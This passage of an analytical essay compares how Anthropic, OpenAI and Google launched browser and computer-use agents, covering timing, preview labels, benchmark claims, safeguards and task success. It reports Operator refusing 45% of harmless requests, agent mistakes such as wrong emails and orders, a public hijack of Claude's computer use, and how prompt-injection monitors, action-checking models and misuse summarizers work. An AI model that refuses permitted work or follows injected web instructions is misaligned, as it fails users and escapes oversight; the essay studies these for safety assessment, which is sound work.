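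The shortest intervals between launches were too short for a company to build a product in reply. Much of the work has to happen in sequence, so adding people helps only a little. Engineers need a trained model before they can test it properly. Testers then find faults, engineers fix them, and testers check that the fixes work and haven't broken anything else. A browser also has to import bookmarks and passwords, and run reliably on many machines.

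The last steps are much quicker. Once the product works, the company mainly has to publish an announcement, make sure it has enough servers and give the first users access. It can move those steps by several days without redoing any work, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.2.

A company reacting to a rival's news can therefore bring a launch forward only by the time left before the planned date, and it loses whatever testing was due in the days it gains. But it can postpone a product for months, or abandon it, because the rival has given its staff more urgent work.

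### The "code red" of December 2025

Sam Altman sent OpenAI staff a "code red" memo on 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3. He asked them to delay work including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

PPC Land, which dates the memo a day late, listed the postponed projects as advertising, health and shopping agents, and Pulse. The staff who stayed on ChatGPT were to make it faster, more reliable and easier to personalise, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier, as Goldman (2025) recalled.

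The evidence here is better than for any of the launches. Altman wrote the memo to tell employees what to do, and reporters obtained its contents within a day. OpenAI had also been counting on several of the delayed projects, including advertising, to help it break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025), so Altman is unlikely to have postponed them just for appearances.

Bloomberg had its own source for the memo but credited The Information with the detail about agents, so several news stories may rest on one outlet's reading of the memo. It is also unclear how long the delay lasted, since the memo was only an instruction to delay work and OpenAI had published no dates for the health and shopping agents. Work on its existing agents evidently continued, since later that month OpenAI described new defences for Atlas against prompt injection. Even so, there is about a nine in ten chance that competition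 set back some of OpenAI's agent work.

The delay-cost model leaves out this effect because it assumes each product has its own staff. Gemini 3 threatened ChatGPT, which brought in most of OpenAI's users, so engineers became more useful working on ChatGPT than on a shopping agent. OpenAI then delayed the agent even though nobody had launched a better one.

Taking people off an agent without moving its launch date would be worse than postponing the launch. In the example with $100 million of expected harm and a delay cost of $500,000 a day, suppose the company moves half the testers to another project and k, the rate at which testing removes risk, falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The best launch date stays at day 69, because slower testing leaves more to fix but also makes each extra day less useful. The expected harm at launch, however, doubles from $25 million to $50 million. If the company instead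 stops all work on the agent and brings the whole team back later, it launches later but with the original $25 million of expected harm.

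## How the launches were labelled, restricted and compared with rivals

If rivals influenced these releases at all, the influence should be easier to find in the wording of the announcements than in the launch dates. A company can rewrite an announcement as late as the morning of the launch, even if it can't finish the agent sooner.

The table gives the label each company chose and the people who could use the product at launch.

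| Date | Product | Label | Users at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude's computer use | Public beta | Any developer |
| Dec 2024 | Project Mariner | Research prototype | Trusted testers |
| Jan 2025 | Operator | Research preview | US subscribers paying $200 a month |
| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | None | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers |
| Aug 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Research preview | 1,000 Max subscribers |
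| Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Public preview | Any developer |
| Oct 2025 | Agent mode in Atlas | Preview | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with Macs |

### Preview labels

Google's first label for Mariner, "research prototype", is almost the same as OpenAI's for Operator, "research preview", but neither company seems to have copied the other. In November 2024, four weeks before Google published its label, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would release Operator as a research preview. Each company also used its label for another product. OpenAI had called the original ChatGPT a research preview in 2022. Google called Project Astra, a general assistant it was testing on phones, a research prototype in Pichai's *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, the same post that presented Mariner.

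The labels were a poor guide to how a company sold the product. *Introducing Google AI Ultra* (Ben-Yair, 2025) announced a $249.99-a-month plan that included Mariner. Google DeepMind's product page, *Project Mariner*, offered the agent to those subscribers but still called it a research prototype.

OpenAI dropped the "preview" label for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, even though it warned that the agent's extra tools and larger audience made its overall risk higher than Operator's. Rivals kept their own labels, though they might have worried about looking behind. Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome 40 days later as a research preview, and Google called its October model a public preview. OpenAI went back to "preview" for the agent in Atlas, which worked inside the user's own browser.

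Anthropic's August label matches the one OpenAI had used in January, but "public beta" would not have suited a pilot that most of the public couldn't join. Anthropic returned to "beta" in November, when it let in every Max subscriber.

### Warnings that recur

In October 2024, Anthropic said it expected computer use to "improve rapidly over time", and seven weeks later Google used the same phrase about Mariner. This is the closest match between two companies' wording. Google's writers had very likely seen Anthropic's announcement, since Google Cloud was one of the three services that offered Claude's computer use from the first day. But such an ordinary phrase is weak evidence of copying, and Google would surely have promised improvement in some form anyway.

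Anthropic described computer use as "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and OpenAI wrote that Operator was "still learning, evolving and may make mistakes". ITPro thought that OpenAI's warning echoed Anthropic's, though the two have hardly any words in common beyond their similar meaning.

The companies' warnings differed in detail, so they look like findings from each company's own tests rather than copies of each other's. Anthropic listed scrolling, dragging and zooming as difficulties, Google admitted that Mariner was slow and not always accurate, and OpenAI mentioned slideshows and calendars. Mariner was plainly slow in a demonstration that Engadget described, taking close to 12 minutes to find contact details for four companies. The specific warnings probably arose because all the agents were unreliable, each with its own weaknesses.

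The general warnings look more like routine caution. OpenAI repeated "may make mistakes" in its October announcement of Atlas, although it had replaced the model behind its agent since January. Google adds such warnings almost automatically. In a footnote to the September announcement of Gemini in Chrome, Torres told users to check responses for accuracy. When Google introduced auto browse in 2026, it put the notice "Generative AI is experimental" on the AI-generated audio version of its post. Nobody has reported whether lawyers asked for these warnings, but a company has good reason to include them whether or not it has a rival.

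### Who could use the agents, and when

Who got access first depended partly on the type of product. All three companies released their first consumer agents to a small group first, while Anthropic opened its developer tool to every developer on launch day. Developers supply their own machines, so the seller takes on less of the risk. But Google and OpenAI also restricted developer access. Google let selected testers use its tool for at least 140 days before opening it to everyone in October 2025, and OpenAI offered its developer model only to selected customers in March 2025.

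In January 2025, Mariner was still limited to a small group of users, but Anthropic had put no such limit on Claude's computer use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality* wrongly described Claude's feature as limited in the same way.

OpenAI promised to extend Operator to cheaper plans "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". Anthropic said it would expand the Chrome pilot gradually as it developed stronger safety measures. Neither company gave a date or a measurable threshold, so outsiders can't check whether either met its own condition or expanded sooner because of competition.

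The dates when companies expanded access are a better test of whether they were responding to rivals, because a company can widen access to a working product within days. The next table shows each expansion, how long the previous limit had lasted, and how long it had been since either of the other two companies last gave more people access to an agent.

| Expansion | Date | Days under previous limit | Rival's latest release or expansion | Days since |
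|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner to US Ultra subscribers | 20 May 2025 | 160 | OpenAI's developer model | 70 |
| OpenAI's web agent to Plus and Team | 17 Jul 2025 | 175 | Mariner to Ultra subscribers | 58 |
| ChatGPT agent to Enterprise and Edu | 8 Aug 2025 | 22 | Mariner to Ultra subscribers | 80 |
| Claude for Chrome to 10,000 users | 16 Sep 2025 | 21 | ChatGPT agent to Enterprise and Edu | 39 |
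| Claude for Chrome to the rest of the waitlist | 29 Sep 2025 | 13 | ChatGPT agent to Enterprise and Edu | 52 |
| Google's developer model to all developers | 7 Oct 2025 | At least 140 | Claude for Chrome to the rest of the waitlist | 8 |
| Claude for Chrome to all Max subscribers | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | Atlas | 34 |
| Claude for Chrome to all paid plans | 18 Dec 2025 | 24 | Atlas | 58 |

Seven of the eight expansions came more than a month after a rival's. The exception was Google's, which came sooner after Anthropic expanded access to its consumer extension, but it does not look like a convincing response. Google had already missed its own deadline, and Anthropic's closest equivalent to Google's product was a developer tool that had been open to everyone for 350 days.

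Including Perplexity adds one more short gap, because Comet went on sale eight days before OpenAI opened its agent to Plus and Team subscribers. OpenAI had promised access within a few days, but BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* reproduces a post of 24 July in which the company announced that the rollout was complete and apologised for the delay. OpenAI could have hurried the launch, or it could have had more demand than it expected.

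Google's May expansion was also like Operator's launch in that both companies sold an agent only to Americans on their most expensive plan. OpenAI's $200 subscription may have encouraged Google to try a similar price. But Google bundled Mariner with video generation, YouTube Premium and 30 terabytes of storage, so if it was imitating OpenAI, it was copying the subscription in general more than the agent.

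Atlas and Microsoft's agent in Edge both appeared during Anthropic's longest pause, from 29 September to 24 November, and may have added some pressure to resume. Anthropic cited three months of testing and linked to a post about its defences against prompt injection. It resumed 34 days after Atlas appeared, which would have been enough time to react, but also to finish work it had already planned.

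### Which rivals the companies named

In October 2024, Anthropic compared Claude's OSWorld score with that of "the next-best AI system", which it did not name. In the same announcement, it named OpenAI's o1-preview as a model Claude had beaten at coding. Anthropic probably did not name the OSWorld system because no large rival yet sold a computer-use agent.

Google chose not to name a rival when it announced Mariner in December. It reported Mariner's result on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, and called it "state-of-the-art". It also wrote that Mariner showed it was "becoming technically possible to navigate within a browser", although Google's own cloud customers had been able to try this with Claude for seven weeks. The omission shows little either way, because a large company does not want to advertise a smaller one's product.

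OpenAI was the first of the three to compare its agent with a named competitor's, in a January 2025 chart of OSWorld results that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI may have chosen OSWorld partly to make this comparison, because the benchmark tests control of a whole desktop and Operator worked only in a browser. But OpenAI also planned to sell the underlying model to developers, who might want desktop control. The comparison was fair to Anthropic, because OpenAI's summary table used the 22.0% Claude had scored when allowed extra steps rather than its headline 14.9%. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Operator, an AI Agent for Web-Based Tasks* then reported that Operator outperformed Claude on all three of OpenAI's chosen benchmarks.

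OpenAI left Mariner out when it announced a new record on WebVoyager. Its own table listed the same score, 87.0%, for its model and the best earlier web agent, so the record held only among agents that see the screen and use a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Mariner also read the text and code behind the page, so it fell outside that group. Google's published score of 83.5% wouldn't have changed the table, but The Decoder noted that Mariner had reached up to 90.5%, which would have put it ahead of OpenAI's model. OpenAI named no holder for any of the earlier records in the table, so the omission may not have been aimed at Google.

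OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July, eight days after the browser agent Comet went on sale, and mostly compared it with OpenAI's own older models and with human experts. The only competing product it named was Microsoft's Copilot in Excel, on a test of spreadsheet editing. These comparisons suggest that OpenAI was thinking about office work, and they give another reason to doubt that Comet prompted the launch.

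Anthropic published no scores for ordinary tasks in its August announcement of Claude for Chrome. It reported only how often prompt injection attacks succeeded, and compared the results with those for its earlier computer-use tool. This fits the pilot's stated purpose of safety research. Anthropic mentioned competitors only once, saying that other browser agents were already emerging.

### Claims to be first or best

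Anthropic called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "the first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta". "Frontier" usually means one of the most capable general models of the day, so the claim excludes smaller models and research systems. Some of those could already operate a computer, as Anthropic acknowledged when it gave the score of the next-best one. "In public beta" excludes unreleased agents, such as those Google and OpenAI were developing.

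Within those limits the claim appears to be correct, though it covers only who released first, not who invented the technology or built the best product. The words "in public beta" are weak evidence that Anthropic had OpenAI in mind. Anthropic almost certainly knew that OpenAI was working on an agent, and the words would be a natural precaution in that case, but they were also the product's label.

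OpenAI claimed a first only among its own products. It wrote that ChatGPT agent marked the first time users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web, which was true in the narrow sense that Operator, its earlier agent, had run on a separate website.

Google DeepMind made the broadest claim, writing in October 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Computer Use "outperforms leading alternatives on multiple web and mobile control benchmarks". Its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) compares the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent. Google's model came first in every row of the results table where it had a score. It had no score on OSWorld because it couldn't yet control a desktop, but Google still included its rivals' results on that benchmark.

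Google compared its model with fewer alternatives than its wording suggested. It mainly included tools that developers could use through an API, so it left out ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's newest agent, and used the model behind Operator instead. That is reasonable for a developer product, but the OpenAI model was more than eight months old. On the phone benchmark, Google had no result for OpenAI because it lacked access to the model.

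Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) warns that self-reported WebVoyager results "are difficult to compare", since each developer removes different out-of-date tasks. Google kept 559 of the original 643. For a more even test, it used results from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, which gave all the models the same tasks on the same websites on the same day. But Browserbase was not a disinterested judge, because it had also helped train the new Gemini models, under a partnership with Google DeepMind described in its *Training & evaluating browser agents*.

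The results suggest that the tests did not suit every model equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4 on two of the three benchmarks that Google or Browserbase ran, although Anthropic's figures put it far ahead of Sonnet 4 on OSWorld. This makes the size of Google's lead doubtful, though it doesn't make Google's claim false. By June 2026 the order had changed. On a leaderboard from Stagehand (2026), Browserbase's software for building browser agents, Claude Fable 5 was first, Sonnet 4.5 was eighth and Google's October model was lower still.

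Google's table included Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released only eight days earlier. Somebody must have run the tests and added the results in the last week before the launch, which is good evidence that Google was following its rivals closely.

### A shared name and a shared layout

Google also adopted Anthropic's terminology. In September 2024, Hassabis's schedule referred to the technology as "UI Actions", and in December Google wrote of Gemini's "user interface action-capabilities". By May 2025 it was promising developers "computer use", Anthropic's name for its feature, and in October it used the phrase in its model's name. BGR's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Is An AI Model* noted that all three companies were using the term. Google had a practical reason to adopt it, because a common name helps developers find and compare products. But Google probably would not have chosen that exact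 phrase if its rivals had called the technology something else.

Willison saw a similarity between Operator and Anthropic's demonstration, since both put the chat on the left and the agent's screen on the right. The shared layout is less informative because a user supervising an agent has to read its messages and watch its actions at the same time, which is easiest with the two side by side.

Later products support this explanation. Willison described a chat panel next to the web page in Atlas, and PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users* (2025) described a similar sidebar for Claude. Google also gave Gemini in Chrome a side panel. In OpenAI's pictures of Atlas, the chat is on the right, whereas Operator had it on the left. The chat moved because users of a browser focus mainly on the page, rather than on the conversation as in Operator.

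That leaves the choice of side as the only detail OpenAI might have copied for Operator. Even if designers picked a side at random, the two products would match half the time, so the match at most doubles the odds that OpenAI copied the layout rather than designing it independently. Anthropic's demonstration was also sample software for developers to build on, so copying its layout would have been unremarkable.

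### Where a rival changed the wording

Some parts of these announcements would certainly have been different without a rival. If Anthropic had released nothing, OpenAI could not have put Claude on its OSWorld chart, and Google could not have claimed to beat Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's remark about emerging browser agents also depended on other companies' products. Google's adoption of the term "computer use" very probably depended on a rival too (perhaps an 80% chance).

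The chance that a rival made a real difference is at most about one in ten for each of three choices: the preview labels, the warnings and Operator's layout. Each company had its own reasons for these choices, which often match its earlier habits better than a competitor's latest announcement. Access limits are harder to judge because the decisions to lift them were private, but the long gaps make a quick reaction unlikely in most cases.

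The clearest responses to rivals are also the easiest to make. A company can change a chart or a sentence in a few days without committing itself to anything, so it could include one in a launch whose date it had fixed months before. Google's table, for example, included a rival's eight-day-old model in an announcement that Google had originally promised for the summer.

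## The safeguards each agent shipped with

Safeguards take longer to change than the wording of an announcement. To make an agent pause before a purchase, for example, a company has to train it to recognise purchases and then test how often it fails to ask for confirmation. If a rival led a company to add or skip such a safeguard, that would also affect users more than if it led the company to redraw a benchmark chart.

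Safeguards are only comparable between products of the same type. A company that sells a model to developers leaves much of the protection to them, while a company that sells a finished agent has to provide it itself. Claude's computer use should therefore be compared with OpenAI's and Google's developer tools, and Operator with other consumer agents.

### Tools for developers

Anthropic's protections in October 2024 dealt mainly with customers who might misuse Claude. The company used standing instructions to the model and classifiers that flag suspect requests to prevent foreseeable abuse, such as creating social media accounts. It also steered Claude away from registering web domains and set election-related limits on social media posts and government websites.

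*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes another safeguard that Anthropic was already using at launch. It was meant to catch abuse that looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. For example, someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

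To tell the two apart, a language model first summarized what the user wanted and what happened in each exchange. It then analyzed many summaries together, usually all from one customer, and reported on the overall pattern, with a rating of possible harm and references to typical exchanges. Human reviewers read the worrying reports, checked the original exchanges, and could warn or ban the customer.

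Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst real misuse it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That is reassuring, but the system may have missed worse misuse.

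This monitoring looked for harmful users after the event, so it protected other people from Anthropic's customers but did much less to protect the customers from hostile web pages. Against prompt injection, Anthropic relied on training the model and on developers following the advice in its *Computer use (beta)* about isolation, logins, approved websites and human confirmation. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* names the UK AI Safety Institute and METR, an independent evaluation group, as outside experts that examined the new model before release.

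OpenAI built more safeguards into its developer tool in March 2025. *New tools for building agents* (2025) lists checks for prompt injection, confirmation prompts for sensitive tasks, better detection of policy violations, and tools to help developers isolate the machine. OpenAI also ran extra safety tests because developers could let the model control a whole operating system, whereas Operator had worked only in a browser. It still recommended human oversight for work outside the browser, where the model was less reliable.

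Google went further with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025. A safety service outside the model checked each proposed action before the customer's software carried it out. The service could allow the action, require confirmation or block it. According to Google DeepMind, actions that needed confirmation included payments, messages, file changes, and access to health or financial records. The service also blocked sites known for illegal or dangerous content.

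Google's terms forbade developers to bypass a required confirmation. Google's *Computer Use* developer guide, in a version written after the launch, includes sample code that shows the user why the agent paused and ends the task if the user refuses to confirm. But the customer's software performs the click, so a careless developer could break the rule, and Google would have to detect the violation. The guide also includes sample instructions that make the agent fill in a form completely but stop before the last, irreversible step. Google left developers to isolate the machine, restrict the websites and keep logs.

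| Protection | Anthropic, Oct 2024 | OpenAI, Mar 2025 | Google, Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any developer | Selected developers | Any developer |
| Confirmations | Recommended | Prompts supplied | Compulsory when the safety service asked |
| Prompt injection | Training and advice | Added safety checks | Training and a check on each action |
| Isolated machine | Recommended | Tools supplied | Recommended |
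| Misuse | Classifiers and summaries | Enhanced detection | Filters and blocked sites |

Google did not assess the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers catastrophic risks, on the grounds that the model could only control browser and phone interfaces. Anthropic and OpenAI had both checked their first agents for such risks.

### Operator

OpenAI ran Operator's browser on its own servers, so it could supply protections that customers of a developer tool have to add themselves. The Operator system card divides the risks into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and attacks by websites.

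OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests, it refused 97% of tasks involving illicit activities, 97% of prohibited financial tasks and every search for sensitive personal data. OpenAI also blocked some websites and planned to use automated and human review to find abuse after launch. Operator's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests. On a test designed for ChatGPT, it refused 45% of them, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

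To measure mistakes, OpenAI gave the model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, with the safeguards switched off. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were potentially serious or at least partly irreversible:

- The model sent an email to the wrong person.
- It removed labels from emails in bulk, on two occasions.
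- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

OpenAI's main safeguard was to make Operator ask for confirmation before taking an action with outside effects, such as sending an email or placing an order. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, and Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

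A cut of that size would leave 1.3 errors per 100 tasks. If it applied equally to serious errors, one would occur in every 200 tasks. These figures are rough, partly because five serious errors in 100 tasks is a small sample. The true rate of serious errors without safeguards could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

The 90% estimate also seems to depend on attentive users. It is close to the 92% rate at which Operator asked for confirmation, which would make sense if users caught nearly every mistake they were shown. If they caught only half, confirmations would remove 46% of the errors, leaving 2.7 serious ones per 100 tasks. SiliconANGLE raised this problem in its coverage of Anthropic's browser agent, warning that all computer users eventually develop "automation bias". Operator's users had many chances to develop it, since Willison, in *8 posts tagged “computer-use”*, noted how often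 the agent asked for permission in OpenAI's demonstration.

Other protections did not rely on the user approving a prompt. Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions, stock trades and other high-stakes decisions, and it did so in 94% of test cases. It handed control to the user to enter passwords and card details. On sensitive sites such as email services, a feature called watch mode paused the task if the user became inactive or left the page, though it couldn't ensure that the user read what was on the screen.

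To guard against prompt injection, OpenAI added a monitor, a separate model that checked the screen during a task and paused Operator if it detected a suspected attack. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor sensitive and could update it without retraining the agent. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI substantially improved the monitor's detection rate within a day.

OpenAI's staff first tested Operator with no safeguards, ready to step in before it did any real harm. The company then added its first protections and gave access to outside testers in twenty countries, who tried to get around them. These testers used mock websites, databases and emails when a real attack might have hurt someone. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst real-world risks.

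OpenAI kept all these layers when it moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025. On the same test as before, the new version asked for 94% of needed confirmations, including every one before a financial transaction. OpenAI also reported that needless refusals fell from 30% to 13% on a test of agent tasks, while refusals of illicit tasks rose from 97% to 100%. The new version did slightly worse than the original in some categories of ordinary disallowed content, such as threatening harassment (98% against 100%).

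### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent kept Operator's refusals, confirmations, takeover, watch mode and automated monitoring. It could also run code and read from connected services such as Gmail, so OpenAI limited these new abilities.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the agent's terminal, where it ran code, could use the network only to download images, certain datasets and related information. That made it harder for a hijacked agent to send private data elsewhere. OpenAI also disabled ChatGPT's memory because an attack might have extracted details from earlier conversations. Connected services gave the agent information, but OpenAI said the user still had to log in through the browser before the agent could act on those sites. Users could delete all browsing data and log the agent out everywhere with one click in the settings.

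OpenAI wrote that it might revisit watch mode, the network restrictions and the ban on memory after seeing how the product worked in practice.

In the July system card's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for 91.0% of needed confirmations, compared with 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version. The Operator figures are slightly lower than those OpenAI had published earlier, probably because OpenAI had changed the test or the scoring. On a separate test of critical actions, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

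The new agent did worse at refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. It refused 89% of them, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the o3 version in May. The agent would normally ask the user before moving any money, which might limit the damage, but a confirmation would do little to stop an unwise transfer that the user had requested. The new agent also scored lower than o3 Operator on some measures of resistance to prompt injection.

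### Agents in the user's own browser

Google's Project Mariner worked in Chrome from December 2024. It would not enter payment details, so the user had to enter them to make a purchase.

In its August 2025 pilot, Anthropic let users of Claude for Chrome grant or withdraw access to each website. Claude asked for permission before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked it from several categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Users could choose an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude worked with less supervision but kept some protections for highly sensitive actions.

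At launch, Anthropic had only "begun to build and test" advanced classifiers for suspicious instructions. It instead limited the possible damage by admitting only 1,000 people and asking for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Willison (2025) considered this the most clear-sighted approach to date but still expected it to fail, because it relied on ordinary users to make good security decisions. Anthropic's later guide, *Using Claude for Chrome safely*, describes classifiers that scan all untrusted content before it can affect Claude.

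OpenAI gave the agent in Atlas fewer tools than it gave ChatGPT agent. The Atlas agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or access other apps on the computer. It also could not use saved passwords, autofill data or ChatGPT's memories, according to an OpenAI help page. But it could work in accounts where the user was already signed in, unless the user chose logged-out mode. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) describes a control for setting this access site by site, and an on-screen warning that attacks might still succeed.

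Atlas kept watch mode for certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions. The day after launch, Willison tried the agent on GitHub and an online banking site and found that it continued working after he switched to another application. The test was small, and OpenAI had promised the feature only on specific sites, but a bank is the kind of site it had given as an example.

The University of Sydney's *OpenAI Atlas browser comes with safety risks* (2025) called Atlas a downgrade in browser security. Browsers normally keep websites apart, so hostile code on one can't read data from another. An agent has to work across several sites to be useful, and a hijacked agent could carry information between them.

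Google tried to restore some of that separation in Chrome. The Gemini assistant it added in September 2025 could not yet act on pages, so it needed few of these protections. In December, before the wider release of the agent features, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explained the planned safeguards.

The most unusual safeguard is a second model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It sees a description of the action but not the contents of the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. Suppose a user asks for a T-shirt and text on a malicious page leads the agent to propose opening the user's email. The second model can reject that action because it is unrelated to buying a T-shirt.

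Google also planned for Chrome to limit each task to relevant websites. In the full design, the agent can only read some of these sites but can also click and type on others, and it can pass information only to the second group. Google first built a simpler version with a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act. The agent had to ask the user before visiting banking or medical sites on a fixed list, signing in with a saved password or taking sensitive steps such as making payments. A classifier checked every page for injected instructions.

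The next table compares the consumer agents, using Google's December plan for Chrome.

| Agent | Browser | Money | Logins | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI's servers | Refused bank transactions | User signed in during a session | Monitor paused the task |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's servers | Refused bank transfers | User signed in during a session | Monitors, filters and network limits |
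| Claude for Chrome | User's own | Blocked financial sites | Existing logins, with permission for each site | Classifiers under test |
| Atlas | User's own | Required the user to watch on some financial sites | Existing logins, with a logged-out mode | Systems to detect and block attacks |
| Gemini in Chrome | User's own | Asked before opening banking sites | Asked before using saved passwords | Second model, site limits and classifier |

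### Whether later agents learned from earlier ones

If companies learned from earlier agents, protections should improve between products of the same type. The developer tools fit this pattern. Anthropic recommended human confirmation, OpenAI supplied the prompts for it five months later, and Google eventually made it compulsory for risky actions. But the trend doesn't show where the ideas came from, because companies also had more time to develop protections and Anthropic had recommended human confirmation from the start.

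When companies name the source of a safeguard, they usually cite their own work or published research. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent's controls as a stronger version of Operator's. Parker traces Chrome's second model partly to an existing design that uses two language models and partly to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project. This is only modest evidence that the companies were not copying each other, because they have little reason to credit a competitor.

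OpenAI is the company most likely to have learned from a rival, given Zaremba's criticism of Anthropic's precautions. Willison reported that a security researcher, Johann Rehberger, had publicly hijacked Claude's computer use within three days of its launch. OpenAI then had three months before it released Operator. But a consumer agent would have needed confirmations and some defence against prompt injection anyway. I think there is about a one-in-three chance that Anthropic's launch led OpenAI to add or strengthen at least one safeguard.

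### Whether competition weakened the protections

OpenAI kept all of Operator's main layers of safeguards in ChatGPT agent, although several rivals were working on browser agents by then. Google's delays with its Chrome agent are also evidence against a rush to release. In December, Gülen (2025) reported in *Google details security guardrails for Chrome’s new AI agents* that the wider rollout was still to come in the following months.

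The drop in refusals of financial tasks is the clearest measured decline. Competition could have caused it, if OpenAI wanted to launch before fixing the problem. But ChatGPT agent was a new model trained to use more tools, and such changes can weaken one behaviour while improving another. OpenAI also published the lower score beside the better one from May, though it could easily have left out the May score.

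The evidence of haste is slightly stronger for Atlas. Its launch post referred readers to the ChatGPT agent system card for details of Atlas's red-teaming, but that card was three months old and described an agent that ran on OpenAI's servers. Willison complained that the post said too little about prompt injection. The next day, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, gave a fuller account, saying that OpenAI had done extensive red-teaming and added new systems to detect attacks for this launch. So OpenAI had done further work on Atlas but had not documented it well by release day.

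A list of features can also hide the effect of competition. In the delay-cost model, a hurried company tests for fewer days and accepts more remaining risk, but it could still include every safeguard it had planned. Too little testing could explain watch mode's apparent failure on a banking site, though ordinary bugs survive long testing too. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that competition left Atlas with a weaker or less tested safeguard than it would otherwise have had.

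### How much the form of the product explains

OpenAI sold the same model in two forms within seven weeks. In Operator, OpenAI provided the browser and could pause it when the user looked away. Developers who bought the model had to run the machine themselves, so OpenAI gave them tools and advice for isolating it. Because the company and the model were the same, most of the difference in safeguards must come from the form of the product.

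The product's form also explains some of the changes in Atlas. Code run on a company's virtual machine mainly puts that machine at risk, but code run on a user's Mac might damage the user's files. OpenAI therefore had good reason to stop the agent from running code and downloading files when it moved the agent into Atlas. Logged-out mode also became more useful once the agent worked in a browser that was already logged in to the user's accounts.

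Even products of the same type differed in strictness. Anthropic blocked financial sites in its Chrome extension, OpenAI let Atlas use them under supervision, and Google planned to have its agent ask the user first. The developer tools of 2026 also differ in their default settings. Anthropic runs classifiers for prompt injection automatically, and customers have to contact support to turn them off. Google's equivalent check for Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models is off until the developer turns it on, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026). These differences seem to reflect company policy more than technical necessity.

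When OpenAI moved its agent from a hosted browser to the user's own, it gave up a layer of separation that confirmation prompts don't fully replace. Its long rivalry with Chrome is a more likely reason for the change than any competing agent's launch, because OpenAI was considering a browser before Comet or Claude for Chrome was available. Still, both products already offered agents with access to existing logins when OpenAI made the change, so it may have felt it had to match them.

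## How ready the agents were when released

A list of safeguards shows what a developer was worried about, but not how well its agent worked at release. Three kinds of evidence help show that: the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished, the share of prompt injections that succeeded against it, and how many people kept using it. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, an agent that fails partway through most tasks is of little use to its owner, but it may also fail partway through an attacker's instructions.

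### Task success

Claude averaged 14.9% on OSWorld in October 2024, and its results varied widely by type of task. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* shows that Claude completed 54.2% of operating system tasks, but only 7.7% of tasks in office programs and 7.9% of those involving several applications. People scored between 70% and 75% on all three.

Claude was allowed 15 actions per task in that test. When Anthropic allowed 50 and improved the instructions, the overall score rose to 22%. The score on office tasks more than doubled, to 17.9%, but the score on tasks across several applications reached only 10.9%. This was a serious weakness, because many people would want such an agent to carry information between otherwise unconnected programs.

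Three months later, OpenAI reported 38.1% for Operator's model. A later test suggests that the model's lead over Claude was probably closer to 10 points than to the 23 implied by that figure. In July 2025, the team that maintains OSWorld ran the developers' version of OpenAI's model on a revised edition of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified. The model scored 31.3% with 50 actions and 26.0% with 15, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the team's official results. These scores don't contradict OpenAI's figure, because the benchmark had been revised.

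| Result from | System | Edition of OSWorld | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15 actions | Original | 14.9% |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 actions | Original | 22.0% |
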